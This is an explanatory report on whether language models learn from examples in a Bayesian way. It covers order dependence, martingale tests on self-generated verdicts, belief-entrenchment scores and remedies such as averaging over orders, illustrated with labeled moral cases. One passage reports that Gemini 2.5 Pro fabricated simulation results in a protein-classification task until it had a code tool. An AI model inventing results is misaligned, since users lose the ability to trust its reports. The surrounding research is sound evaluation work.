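Unlike a label such as "foo", "wrong" already has a meaning before the examples give it a use. Gao and Gao tested meaningful labels on subjects other than morality. For instance, they labeled sentences "animal" or "food", either correctly or with the two words exchanged. In Qwen3-4B, the log-odds of the answer consistent with the examples averaged 5.40 with correct labels and 0.35 with exchanged ones. The examples and the meanings of the words had about equal influence, reinforcing each other when the labels were correct and nearly canceling when they were exchanged. Gao and Gao didn't reorder the examples.

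The prediction for moral cases is therefore an inference. Suppose an unfavorable order lowers the log-odds of the answer that follows the examples by 1, a shift like those seen with invented labels. With correct labels, the probability of that answer would fall from about 99.5% to 98.8%. With exchanged labels, it would fall from 59% to 34%, which would change the verdict. Order should then matter most when the examples contradict the model's existing moral judgments, for example by labeling the hospital case "wrong" and the television case "not wrong". It should rarely change verdicts when the examples agree with those judgments.

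However, the shift might differ in size with moral words. Some of the heads that act as brakes also restrain the influence of word meaning, and this effect grew with model size in the Qwen3 family. The effect of changing the last verdict could therefore depend on what the verdict word means. "Not wrong" is also an awkward label because it contains the other label, "wrong". Single-word labels such as "wrong" and "fine" would be closer to those that Gao and Gao tested.

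An experimenter could test the prediction by running the same moral cases in the same orders with ordinary verdicts, swapped verdicts and invented labels. With an open model, the experimenter could also restart the position numbers at the beginning of each case, as Chlon and colleagues did. If the order effect largely disappeared while the model still used the examples, the positional encoding would be the likely cause. If the effect remained, the next possible cause to consider would be the causal mask, which prevents the model from using later cases when it processes earlier ones.

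## Testing the martingale property on cases the model generates itself

Another test for Bayesian learning can start from a single order of the labeled cases, without shuffling them. The experimenter asks the model to label some further acts, adds those labels to the prompt as if they were real, and checks whether the model's prediction about a query changes on average. The average shouldn't change, because the added labels came from the model and give it no new information.

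Falck and colleagues introduced this test for language models, using coin tosses, random numbers and patient records. No published study seems to have run it on labeled moral cases, so the moral examples below are calculations.

### What the property requires

Suppose a learner has seen four verdicts on similar acts, three of them "wrong", and uses de Finetti's counting formula. The formula gives a probability of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 0.667, that the next verdict is "wrong". The learner then generates that verdict itself. If it is "wrong", the probability that the one after is also "wrong" rises to 5/7, or 0.714. If it is "not wrong", that probability falls to 4/7, or 0.571. Weighting these two probabilities by the learner's probability for each generated verdict gives 0.667 × 0.714 + 0.333 × 0.571 = 0.667, which equals the original probability.

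The martingale property requires this balance after any set of cases. Writing D for the cases seen so far and v for the imagined verdict:

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid D) = \sum_{v} P(v \mid D)\, P(\text{wrong} \mid D, v)$$

A single imagined verdict can change the prediction a lot. The martingale property requires only that the average prediction stay the same, however many verdicts the learner imagines.

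The left side is the probability that the next verdict is "wrong". The right side is the probability that the verdict after next is "wrong", before the learner knows the next one. Exchangeability means that a sequence has the same probability in every order, so swapping those two verdicts doesn't change the probability, and the two sides must be equal. *One Probability, Two Roles* (2026) proves the same result through de Finetti's theorem, where the prediction is the learner's current estimate of the hidden rate. A Bayesian learner can't expect its own estimate to rise or fall.

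Moral cases describe different acts, but the same reasoning applies if the choice of acts carries no information about the rule. After cases A, B and C, the three-rule learner gives "not wrong" a probability of 0.81 on the airport query. Suppose it first generates a verdict on the man who breaks a promise because he is pulling a child from a river. "Not wrong" has a probability of 0.81 and would raise the airport prediction to 0.89. "Wrong" has a probability of 0.19 and would lower it to 0.48. The probability-weighted average of the two predictions is still 0.81.

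### A learner that leans toward the last label

A recency bias would make the counting learner violate the martingale property. Suppose its prediction is 0.8 times the counting formula's value plus 0.2 times the last label, which counts as 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "not wrong". If the last of the four labels was "wrong", it predicts 0.8 × 0.667 + 0.2 = 0.733.

| Imagined verdict | Probability | Prediction afterwards |
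| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | 0.733 | 0.771 |
| Not wrong | 0.267 | 0.457 |
| Average | | 0.688 |

The prediction drops by 4.6 percentage points on average, so this learner violates the martingale property. The size of the drop also measures order dependence, because it equals the difference between the probabilities the learner assigns to "wrong, not wrong" (0.168) and "not wrong, wrong" (0.122).

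With more imagined verdicts, the average moves to 0.680, then 0.678, and stays there. The learner is as biased as before, but the last label is now an imagined one, which is sometimes "wrong" and sometimes "not wrong", so its effects on the average mostly cancel. A flat average late in a continuation is therefore weak evidence that a model has no recency bias.

Mixing orders can also hide the bias, because rises in some orders offset falls in others. If the last of the four real labels was "not wrong", the prediction starts at 0.533 and rises to 0.625. An experimenter who reshuffled the four real cases before each continuation and pooled the results would see the average fall by only 1.1 percentage points, from 0.683 to 0.672.

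### Why passing is not enough

Some learners satisfy the property exactly and still depend on order. One simple learner keeps a running prediction p and updates it after each label:

$$p_{\text{new}} = (1 - a)\,p + a \times \text{label}$$

A learner that uses exponential smoothing replaces its prediction p with (1 − a)p plus a times the newest label, where a is the weight of that label. When the label is sampled from the learner's own prediction, it is p on average, so the new prediction is on average (1 − a)p + ap, which is p. The learner therefore passes the martingale test for any value of a.

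If a is 0.5 and the learner starts at 0.5, it gives "wrong" a probability of 0.47 after "wrong, wrong, wrong, not wrong" and 0.91 after "not wrong, wrong, wrong, wrong". The same four labels lead to opposite verdicts depending on their order, and no martingale test would detect this.

*A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning* (2022) uses exponential smoothing as an example of predictions that have the martingale property without being exchangeable. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, explain that a sequence with this property becomes approximately exchangeable far into the future. This guarantee is almost trivial for the smoothing learner. If the learner keeps adding its own labels, every continuation eventually becomes an unbroken run of one verdict, which is the same in any order.

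So an experimenter still needs to shuffle the real cases, but also needs the martingale test. Shuffling can miss the earlier learner whose probability of "wrong" is 0.5 for the first verdict and 0.9 for the second, while a martingale test detects it after one imagined verdict.

### The first test on language models

Falck and colleagues motivate their test with a drug trial of 100 patients, 50 of whom have results so far. If the company running the trial asks a language model to fill in results for the other 50 one at a time, the model's forecast for a given patient shouldn't depend on whether that patient comes first or last. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) raises the same concern about researchers who use models to simulate survey participants.

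They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, on some tasks, GPT-4. There were three tasks:

- In the Bernoulli task, the model continued a series of coin tosses with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of a 1.
- In the Gaussian task, it continued a series of numbers from a bell curve with a variance of 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1.
- In the symptom-disease task, it predicted diagnoses for a made-up disease that affected 70% of patients with a fever and 30% of those without.

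Each prompt stated that the observations were independent and came from the same distribution. This partly answers the earlier objection from ordered training text.

One study showed a model 20 to 100 observations, generated up to 200 separate continuations, and applied two martingale checks. The first compares the average value in the first half of the continuations with the average in the second half. The second tests whether a generated value predicts the next value better than it predicts later ones. If the learner that leans toward the last label generates a "wrong", the next verdict is "wrong" with probability 0.77 and the one after that with probability 0.73. For the unbiased counting learner, both probabilities are 0.71.

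The second check is more useful for detecting recency because Falck and colleagues reshuffled the real observations before each continuation. As the calculation above suggests, reshuffling hides most of a last-label bias when only averages are compared, but the difference between 0.77 and 0.73 is still visible.

A third check uses the learner's own continuations to measure its uncertainty, a method developed in *Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021). If the property holds, the share of "wrong" verdicts in a long continuation settles at some value, and the spread of these values across continuations shows how unsure the learner is about the true rate. For a Bayesian learner, the spread should roughly halve when the number of real observations quadruples. The smoothing learner would fail this check because its continuations keep ending in runs of one verdict, however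 many real cases it has read.

Even a perfect learner's continuations vary by chance. To allow for this, Falck and colleagues ran a Bayesian model through the same procedure 300 times and used its results to set a 95% interval. A language model failed a check if its result fell outside the interval. For coin tosses, the Bayesian model's prior treated every rate of heads as equally likely, but with 50 tosses, a very different prior changed the interval by only about 0.0001.

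With 50 tosses and continuations of 25, most models stayed within the intervals. The main exception was GPT-4, which failed when the chance of a 1 was 30% or 50%. Failures were more frequent with continuations of 100. When Llama 2 and Mistral continued a series of 100 tosses for another 1,000, they drifted steadily toward 1.

On the Gaussian task with a mean of −1, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the martingale checks, even with short continuations. With a mean of 0, the models often appeared to pass. GPT-3.5 passed with a mean of −1, but no Bayesian learner using the variance stated in the prompt could have made its predictions. The prompt gave the variance as 1, so a Bayesian learner that was unsure of the mean should have generated numbers with a variance above 1. GPT-3.5's numbers had a variance of 0.71.

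GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the symptom-disease task. On the uncertainty check, the spread for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly as observations were added, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident with few observations. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closest to the Bayesian pattern. Falck and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning worsened the results, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only tuned models and generally did worst, though the Gaussian result is evidence against this.

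Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian. Chlon and colleagues reply that models can be Bayesian on average over orders of the examples. Falck and colleagues name their small, synthetic datasets as their main limitation. They also restricted most tests to short continuations, because a single error can spoil a long one. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, 22% of 25-step continuations will contain an error, and 63% of 100-step continuations will. Some of the failures on long continuations may therefore reflect occasional errors rather than a faulty way of learning from examples.

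### Tests on newer models

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the closest repeat on recent models in *From Drift to Coherence*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3.1-32B to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with all earlier answers kept in the context. They prompted each model to give independent samples from its own beliefs. Because each answer was a single letter, they could read the exact probabilities instead of estimating them from samples.

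Llama's average prediction on a commonsense question shifted markedly over roughly the first five answers and then steadied. The other models also drifted early. Kim and colleagues could reduce the drift by starting the list with five "seed" answers that the model had given when asked the question separately.

The steady state can differ substantially from what the model would have said directly. On the commonsense questions, Llama's accuracy was 78% when it answered once and 50% when Kim and colleagues took its answers from the repeated list. With five seed answers, accuracy was 78% again. Some of the drop may come from the long list instructions, which the direct question didn't have.

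Kim and colleagues point out that a steady average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't establish it. The learner that leans toward the last label shows why, since its average also settled after two or three imagined verdicts. They therefore also used a stricter test, in which they took a particular history of answers and compared the model's next prediction with its average prediction several answers later. Seed answers reduced this gap too.

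Repeating one question differs from learning from a set of examples, so these results apply only loosely to few-shot prompts. A prompt with labeled moral cases already contains several verdicts, which might stabilize a model's answers much as the seed answers did. But those verdicts come from the experimenter and may differ from the model's own.

A transformer can do well on this kind of test if its training prepares it. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, trained one only on sequences of ones and zeros, with each sequence's rate of ones drawn at random. They then showed it 32 symbols, five of them ones, and let it continue many times. The distribution of the share of ones across these continuations closely matched the correct Bayesian posterior, which centers on about 18%. When the model started from an empty prompt, the distribution matched the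 prior used in training.

Other recent work tests Bayesian updating without using the model's own samples. Gupta and colleagues concluded from their coin flips that models broadly follow Bayes' rule and err mainly because they start with poor priors, but their method could not detect a model drifting on its own output. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared models' beliefs with the correct posterior in tasks such as classifying fictional proteins. Models without reasoning generally violated Bayes' rule, while modern reasoning models computed the posterior exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. Reasoning might plausibly also help on a martingale test, but nobody seems to have repeated the checks of Falck and colleagues on a current frontier model.

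### Predicting how a belief will change

A different test has a similar name. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, asked whether the direction in which a model's belief moves can be predicted from the belief it starts with. They fitted a line across many questions:

$$\Delta b = \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \varepsilon$$

Here b_prior is the model's belief at the start of a reasoning step, Δb is the change in that belief, and ε is the remaining error. The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. A positive score means beliefs that start high tend to rise and beliefs that start low tend to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

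They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models forecast real events, predicted whether a conference would accept a paper, and considered opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post a view and invite others to argue against it. A separate model, usually GPT-4o, read each step of the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed on a scale from 0 to 1.

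When models reasoned step by step on their own, 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. With a score of 0.103, a belief that starts at 0.8 moves about six percentage points further upward in one reasoning step than one at 0.2. All 18 combinations of model and prompt had a higher score on the opinions than on the forecasts. On forecasts, scores further from zero were associated with less accurate predictions, but He and colleagues couldn't show this association for papers.

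The Reddit opinions are the closest this line of work comes to moral judgment. But the models did not learn from labeled cases, and nobody varied the order of the inputs.

The Martingale Score also differs from the test with generated cases because it averages over what actually happens, so a mistaken prior can affect it. The test with generated cases averages over outcomes the model itself expects, so even a learner with a badly mistaken prior should pass. Suppose a learner gives each of many claims a 90% chance of being true, but only 60% of them are. For each claim, it sees the result of a check that is right 90% of the time. Under Bayes' rule, its belief rises to 0.99 after a positive result and falls to 0.50 after a negative one. It expects these beliefs to average 0.90, but they actually average 0.78 because fewer claims are true than it thinks. An observer who knew this could predict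 the fall, even though the learner updated correctly.

The score can also miss a violation. If every belief rose by five points whatever its starting value, the change would show up in β₀ and leave the slope at zero.

In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the score to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other recent models. The models chose chemistry and biology experiments in batches and saw each batch's results before choosing the next. Scores were negative at every step, meaning the models overreacted to new data. Their beliefs moved about three times as much on the first update as on later ones.

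Akke and colleagues also found a flaw in the original score. If the judge happens to rate a belief too high, the belief will probably look lower at the next measurement even if nothing has changed, which pushes the score down. Their correction predicts the next change from the previous measurement of the belief, because the error in that measurement is independent of the errors in the two measurements that define the change. When they added measurement noise to a simulated rational learner, the original formula gave −0.035 and the corrected version gave +0.002.

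Noise of this kind can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, and it may have made them too small. The two groups probably found opposite signs because He and colleagues studied models thinking through a question, while Akke and colleagues studied models receiving a stream of results. Learning from labeled cases looks more like the second setting, so overreaction to recent cases may be the more likely problem there.

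### A protocol for moral cases

An experimenter could run the martingale test on moral cases as follows.

1. Choose a set of labeled cases, one order for them, and a query. Write a short list of further acts in the same style, without verdicts.
2. In a fresh prompt, show the labeled cases and record the model's direct prediction for the query.
3. In another fresh prompt, show the same cases and ask for a verdict on the first further act. Draw a verdict according to the model's probabilities, then add the act and its verdict to the prompt in the same format as the real cases. Do the same for the rest of the list.
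4. Ask the query and record the prediction.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, average the predictions, and compare the average with the direct prediction.

The random draw in step 3 is essential. If the experimenter always took the most probable verdict, the three-rule learner would label the river case "not wrong" every time. Its airport prediction would then rise from 0.81 to 0.89 in every continuation, and it would fail the test despite being coherent.

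A short list doesn't require sampling. Five acts with two possible verdicts each have only 32 sequences of verdicts, so the experimenter can run every one and weight it by the probability the model gives it. This takes 63 prompts and leaves no sampling error. If a provider returns only text, 200 continuations with one sampled verdict each would leave an error of about 2.8 percentage points.

The experimenter should keep the order of the real cases fixed within each comparison, then repeat the comparison for other orders. The pattern across orders can reveal which label has too much influence. For example, suppose the three-rule learner has the same 20% pull toward the last label. In the order A, B, C, where the last label is "wrong", its direct prediction of "not wrong" on the airport query is 0.65, and its average prediction after one imagined verdict on the river case is 0.73. In the order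 A, C, B, where the last label is "not wrong", the direct prediction is 0.85 and the average is 0.83. In both orders the average moves away from the last real label, as it should if that label had too much weight in the direct prediction.

A further check tests the exchangeability of the generated verdicts directly, using two of the acts, no query and only a few prompts. The experimenter asks for verdicts on the river case and then the airport case, and multiplies the probabilities to get the probability that the model calls both "not wrong". Starting with the airport case should give the same result. For the three-rule learner, it is 0.72 in either order.

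### Hazards of the test

Small errors accumulate in long continuations, so the experimenter should generate only a few verdicts. The models that Falck and colleagues tested mostly passed the coin-toss checks when the continuation was half as long as the real data. For a prompt with eight labeled cases, that would be four verdicts. But Kim and colleagues found that drift can occur within the first few answers, so the experimenter should record the average after each generated verdict.

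If the model writes the acts as well as the verdicts, it may switch from broken promises to theft or lying, and its prediction for the airport query could then change because the subject has changed. A fixed list of acts prevents this, but the list itself might influence the model. Several emergencies in a row, for example, could lead it to give emergencies more weight, whatever the verdicts. To rule this out, the experimenter can include the same acts, without verdicts, in the prompt for the direct prediction.

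Discarding continuations in which the model declines to judge an act, or answers "it depends", could bias the test, because refusals may be more common after some verdicts than after others. Suppose the three-rule learner refused to continue in half of the cases where it had labeled the river rescue "wrong". The average over the remaining continuations would be 0.85 instead of 0.81, a false violation of almost four points. Kim and colleagues excluded any question where more than half of the continuations broke the required format, and a filter like that could introduce the same bias. It is safer to compare only the probabilities of the permitted verdicts, or to keep the continuation and treat the refusal as a third verdict.

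The test also requires the model to treat generated verdicts the same way it treats real ones. Falck and colleagues could access GPT-4 only through a chat interface that marks which text came from the user and which from the model, so they requested each value separately and moved each answer into the user's part of the prompt. A model that distinguishes its own verdicts from real ones might not update on them, and it would then pass only because its prediction never changed. Reporting how much individual continuations change the prediction, as well as the average change, would reveal this.

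Finally, nobody knows the correct prior over moral rules. The martingale property doesn't require one, because the average must equal the direct prediction under any prior. But the experimenter does lose the Bayesian reference interval. With 50 coin tosses, the choice of prior barely affected this interval, but with three or four moral cases it would depend heavily on which rules the reference learner considered and how probable they were at the start. Running every sequence of verdicts removes the need for an interval, except to account for the small variation between identical prompts. The uncertainty check is harder to adapt, since it compares the model with a reference whose likelihood is known. An experimenter could still test whether continuations agree more closely as the prompt gains labeled cases that all fit the same rule.

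## What a failed test shows, what it costs and how to reduce order dependence

A model is not an exact Bayesian learner on cases A, B and C if its verdict on the airport query changes with their order. The same is true if its predictions drift on average as it adds its own verdicts to the prompt. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, and the answer affects which remedies are worth using.

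The experiments below used synthetic data, exam questions, forecasts and other text. None used labeled moral cases, and the moral examples are calculations rather than experimental results.

### Does a violation refute the Bayesian account?

Falck and colleagues think several language models are not exact Bayesian learners, because the models failed martingale tests that such a learner would have passed. Kim and colleagues accept the finding but question how widely it applies, because the tests had models continue a series of random numbers, which is unlike most of what people ask them to do.

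Chlon and colleagues object to the measure itself. In the current version of their paper, revised in 2026, they accept that the violations rule out an exact match between a language model and a Bayesian learner. But they point out that a predictor's score depends only on its predictions for the data in the order they actually arrive, so a model can violate exchangeability and still predict almost as well as a Bayesian learner.

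They score predictions by log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, so a probability of 0.8 for the correct verdict gives a loss of 0.22 nats and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. If the data come from the process that the Bayesian learner assumes, no predictor has a lower expected loss than that learner. At each step, the model's expected loss exceeds the learner's by the KL divergence between the Bayesian prediction and the model's.

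Much of the dispute is about whether "Bayesian" means following Bayes' rule exactly or predicting nearly as well as the rule would. One reliable violation rules out the first, but researchers have to measure the size of the violation to judge the second. The two groups also studied different situations. Chlon and colleagues score models on real data, while the martingale test feeds a model its own predictions. A model with a low loss on real data may still drift over a long continuation, so a company that used it to fill in missing trial results would have reason to worry.

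### The loss from using a single order

Chlon and colleagues split the extra loss into a part that comes from order and a part that doesn't. Let b be the Bayesian prediction, which is the same in every order. Let q_g be the model's prediction after order g, and q̄ the average of these predictions over all the orders considered. The extra loss under one order is

$$KL(b \,\|\, q_g) = \sum_v b(v)\,[\log b(v) - \log q_g(v)]$$

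Averaging over orders, then adding and subtracting log q̄(v), gives

$$E_g\, KL(b \,\|\, q_g) = KL(b \,\|\, \bar q) + \sum_v b(v)\,[\log \bar q(v) - E_g \log q_g(v)]$$

The last sum is the order-averaging gain, which is how much the loss falls when a user averages the model's predictions over several orders instead of picking one order at random. The gain can't be negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms.

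For example, on the airport query, the learner that halves older evidence gives "not wrong" a probability of 0.684 after A, B, C and 0.797 after A, C, B, while the Bayesian learner gives 0.812 in either order.

| | Probability of "not wrong" | Extra loss, in nats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order A, B, C | 0.684 | 0.0419 |
| Order A, C, B | 0.797 | 0.0007 |
| One of the two orders at random | | 0.0213 |
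| Average of the two predictions | 0.740 | 0.0144 |

Averaging cuts the extra loss by about a third, from 0.0213 to 0.0144 nats. The rest remains because the learner discards evidence in both orders, which averaging can't recover. Across all six orders, the learner's average prediction is only 0.67. Averaging does better than a randomly chosen order but not better than the best one. Here, the order A, C, B alone does better than the average.

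### How large the cost is in practice

On simple synthetic data, the extra prediction loss is small. After 256 random ones and zeros, Qwen2.5-7B's log loss on the next symbol was 0.020 bits higher than the Bayesian prediction's, and Qwen2.5-14B's was 0.011 bits higher. For sequences of four different symbols, the differences were 0.039 and 0.022 bits.

Prompts with moral cases are usually much shorter, and the models did worse with short prompts on the four-symbol task. Even after Chlon and colleagues averaged over orders, the smaller model's prediction differed from the Bayesian one by 0.116 bits with four examples and 0.005 bits with 256. Extra loss was also higher on harder tasks. When the model had to predict a number from a noisy linear relationship, its extra loss was 0.388 bits after 25 examples and 0.131 bits after 100.

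A close match to the Bayesian prediction would be weak evidence for the Bayesian account if a simpler rule matched the model just as well. Chlon and colleagues therefore compared the models with a rule that predicts each symbol at its frequency so far. With four symbols and four examples, the smaller model was closer to the Bayesian prediction than to this rule by 0.76 bits. But the frequency rule is a weak comparison in short prompts, because it treats symbols that haven't appeared yet as practically impossible. When they used Laplace's rule instead, which adds one to every count, the difference was at most 0.017 bits, and neither prediction was consistently closer to the models. The result against the frequency rule therefore gives the Bayesian account little support, though the near tie with Laplace's rule doesn't count against it, because Laplace's rule is itself Bayesian.

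The study's best-known benchmark is MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Qwen2.5-7B answered 1,200 of them, each with eight examples in 16 random orders. For a typical question, the probability of the correct answer had a standard deviation of 0.016 across orders. Averaging the predictions across orders reduced log loss by 0.0023 nats and raised accuracy from 69.9% to 70.1%, a difference that chance could explain. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) also found a modest effect on text classification and linear regression, where the standard deviation across orders was about 11% of the average loss.

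Order probably has little effect on MMLU because a model can answer many of the exam questions without any examples. The gain from averaging over orders was larger in two other tests. On multiple-choice maths problems, averaging over eight orders gave a gain of 0.048 nats, though accuracy stayed near 43%. On questions that came with 3 to 60 passages of evidence, averaging over the order of the passages gave a gain of 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B, but only 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B. For the same reason, averaging may help less with familiar moral norms than with an invented norm, which the model can learn only from the prompt.

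### Why a small average cost can hide reversed verdicts

Changing the order of examples can reverse a model's verdict even when averaging over orders barely improves log loss, and the improvement can be much larger when the verdict stays the same. Suppose two orders give "wrong" probabilities of 0.47 and 0.53 on a close case where the Bayesian answer is 0.5. The verdict reverses, but the order-averaging gain is only 0.0018 nats, less than the average gain on MMLU. If the two orders instead give 0.90 and 0.99 and the Bayesian answer is 0.945, the verdict is the same both times, but the gain is 0.032 nats, more than 17 times as large.

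Chlon and colleagues prove that a low loss limits how far predictions can move. The average squared difference between the probabilities under two random orders is at most twice the average extra loss in nats. This limit is loose, because an extra loss of 0.020 bits still permits a typical difference of up to 17 percentage points, enough to move the probability of a verdict from 0.42 to 0.58. Actual movements may be much smaller.

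The average is also a poor guide to how a model performs on an unlucky order. In small networks that Chlon and colleagues trained from scratch, the average prediction over orders was about 0.002 bits per symbol worse than a Bayesian reference, while the worst order they sampled was 0.005 to 0.010 bits worse. Someone who asks a model for one moral verdict sees the result of only one order and doesn't know whether it was a bad one.

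Contested norms are a further problem because the formula needs a reference b, and people disagree about what it should be. For the two predictions in the table, the gain is 0.007 nats if the right probability of "not wrong" is 0.812, but 0.020 nats for someone who puts it at 0.2, perhaps because they think promises almost always bind. For that person, A, B, C also becomes the better order, since 0.684 is closer to 0.2 than 0.797 is.

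One way to avoid needing a moral standard is to use the average prediction itself as the reference. The gain is then the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the orders disagree and is 0.0085 nats in the example. Chlon, Karim and Awada (2026) prove in *Predictable Compression Failures* that the average distance between single-order predictions and their mean is at most the square root of half this divergence. Here that limit is 0.065, and the actual distance is 0.056. Because the divergence measures only disagreement, a model that gave the same bad verdict in every order would score zero.

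### Coherence and belief updating in agents

Order dependence is also incoherent, in the sense that someone could exploit it. Suppose a model trades tickets that pay $1 if a panel rules the airport act "not wrong", and it buys and sells them at its own probabilities. It would sell a ticket for 68.4 cents after A, B, C and buy one for 79.7 cents after A, C, B. A trader who bought in the first conversation and sold in the second would make 11.3 cents whatever the panel decided. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book.

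In October 2026, Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books in models' forecasts of real events. They checked whether the probabilities of exclusive outcomes summed to 1, whether a broader event was at least as probable as a narrower one, and whether two descriptions of the same event got the same probability. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, models broke these rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked related questions in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's violation rate fell to 10%, and Gemma 4 31B broke the rules in one scenario out of 30.

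A shuffling test compares separate conversations, where coherence was poor, so the better results within one conversation don't suggest that a model would pass it. Filbry and colleagues didn't test different orders of the same evidence.

They also measured a practical consequence of poor updating. In their protein task, a model chose experiments, saw the results and updated its probabilities for eight fictional protein classes. Without reasoning, models' final probability for the true class was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched that agent. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results until it had access to a code tool. With the tool, it also matched the Bayesian agent.

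These losses are far larger than those on MMLU, partly because each bad update also leads to a worse choice of experiment. The comparison with moral learning is imperfect because the prompt gave the models the exact probability of each result under each class. A model that reads three cases about promises has to work out for itself how well each verdict fits each rule.

### Averaging over orders and reporting the range

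The simplest remedy is to run the prompt in several orders and average the probabilities. Each additional order requires another call to the model. In the maths test, averaging over two orders instead of one gave an improvement of 0.026 nats, going from two to four gave another 0.014, and going from four to eight gave another 0.007. Since each doubling helped about half as much as the one before, a few orders give most of the benefit.

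Averaging over a random sample of orders doesn't remove the dependence completely. In the made-up airport results with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across orders, averages of 16 random orders would still have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. To get the same answer every time, apart from random noise, a user can average over all possible orders. Sorting the cases alphabetically and then applying a fixed list of rearrangements also works, and takes fewer runs.

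Averaging over orders is a mistake when order carries information, as it does with dated rulings. Taking a majority vote over verdicts instead of averaging probabilities can also produce a rule that few orders support. Suppose a model sees examples about broken promises in five orders. It infers R2 (breaking a promise is wrong unless it prevents serious harm) after two of them, R3 (wrong only if it hurts someone) after another two, and R1 (always wrong) after one. When breaking a promise prevents serious harm but upsets a friend, only R2 gives "not wrong", so "wrong" wins by three votes to two. When it hurts no one and prevents no harm, only R3 gives "not wrong", so "wrong" wins again, and both verdicts match R1 even though only one order led to it.

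Reporting the range avoids this loss of information and takes the same amount of computation. For the made-up airport results, a user would see that "not wrong" ranged from 0.43 to 0.79 and could treat the case as undecided. Chlon, Karim and Awada built a stricter version for questions with evidence. Their system uses the lowest probability across orders to calculate how much information the evidence must supply to reach a target reliability, and it answers only if the estimated available information is large enough. In a test on 528 questions, each in six orders, the 95% interval for the rate of hallucinated answers was 0.0% to 0.7%, but the system declined to answer about a quarter of the questions.

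The rule needs a standard of correctness, such as a database or a calibrated checker, and a contested moral question has none. A user could still withhold a verdict whenever the range crosses 50%. That would remove visible reversals, but a model with a stable bias would pass.

### Reasoning first, or stating a rule first

Reasoning before answering reduces some position biases. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested models on MMLU with every correct answer at A, then repeated the test with B, C and D. Without reasoning, the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions averaged 8.0 percentage points across eight models. Adding "Let's think step by step" cut the average to 3.5 points, though the gap grew for DeepSeek-V3.2 and stayed the same for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek-V3.2 was almost unaffected by position in its thinking mode, which costs more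 to run because it writes out long reasoning.

The study measured accuracy with the correct answer in different positions, so it may have missed changes in individual answers. In the earlier Llama experiment, reasoning nearly removed the preference for particular positions but barely lowered the flip rate. Adding written reasoning to the labeled cases may not remove order effects, since *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* found them with worked solutions, including in reasoning models.

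For moral cases, a user could ask the model to state a rule and then judge the query by it, but the rule may depend on the order in which the model read the cases. A better procedure is to ask for the rule under several orders of the cases, have a person compare the versions and choose one, and then give the model only that rule and the query. The order of the cases can then affect the verdict only through the choice of rule. The procedure requires a human decision and several extra calls, and it loses any detail the rule leaves out. No published study seems to have tested it.

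A more mechanical option is to have the model rate how well each case fits each rule, then multiply the ratings in ordinary software. With three rules and three cases, this takes nine separate prompts, each containing only one case. The product is the same whatever the order of the cases. Filbry and colleagues calculated reference beliefs in much this way for a game of Twenty Questions about animals, using the model's own ratings of how well each answer fitted each animal. But someone has to list the rules and choose their priors, and the method can't discover a rule that isn't on the list.

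### Prompts and networks that ignore order

Sorting the cases into one standard order before writing the prompt takes a few lines of code and guarantees the same prompt whatever order they arrived in. The code then does the sorting that *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* considers doing inside the model. But the user still gets the verdict for only one arbitrary order, and changing "a man" to "one man" in a description could move that case to a new place and change the verdict.

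Changing the network removes order dependence at its source. In *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026) modified three small models that read images and text. Like Egressy and Stühmer's design, theirs gives interchangeable items the same position numbers and prevents them from attending to one another. This made answers much more stable but lowered average accuracy.

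To recover the lost accuracy, they trained each modified model to reproduce the original model's answer probabilities, updating only a small set of added weights in the attention layers. Averaged over tasks, the retrained models got a similar or higher share of questions right under every order than majority voting did, and they needed to run each question in only one order. They also beat ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers by 2.0 to 4.2 percentage points. Cheng and colleagues identified numerical rounding as another, minor cause of order effects. A computer can get slightly different sums when it adds the same numbers in a different order, which could matter when two verdicts are almost tied.

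Networks built from the start to treat examples as a set may lose little or no accuracy. *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning* (2026) proves that its network's predictions don't depend on the order of the examples. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026), a small network scored 78.3% on a synthetic task with positional encoding and 78.2% without it. Both networks were purpose-built, so neither result shows that a general language model could read moral cases this way without losing accuracy.

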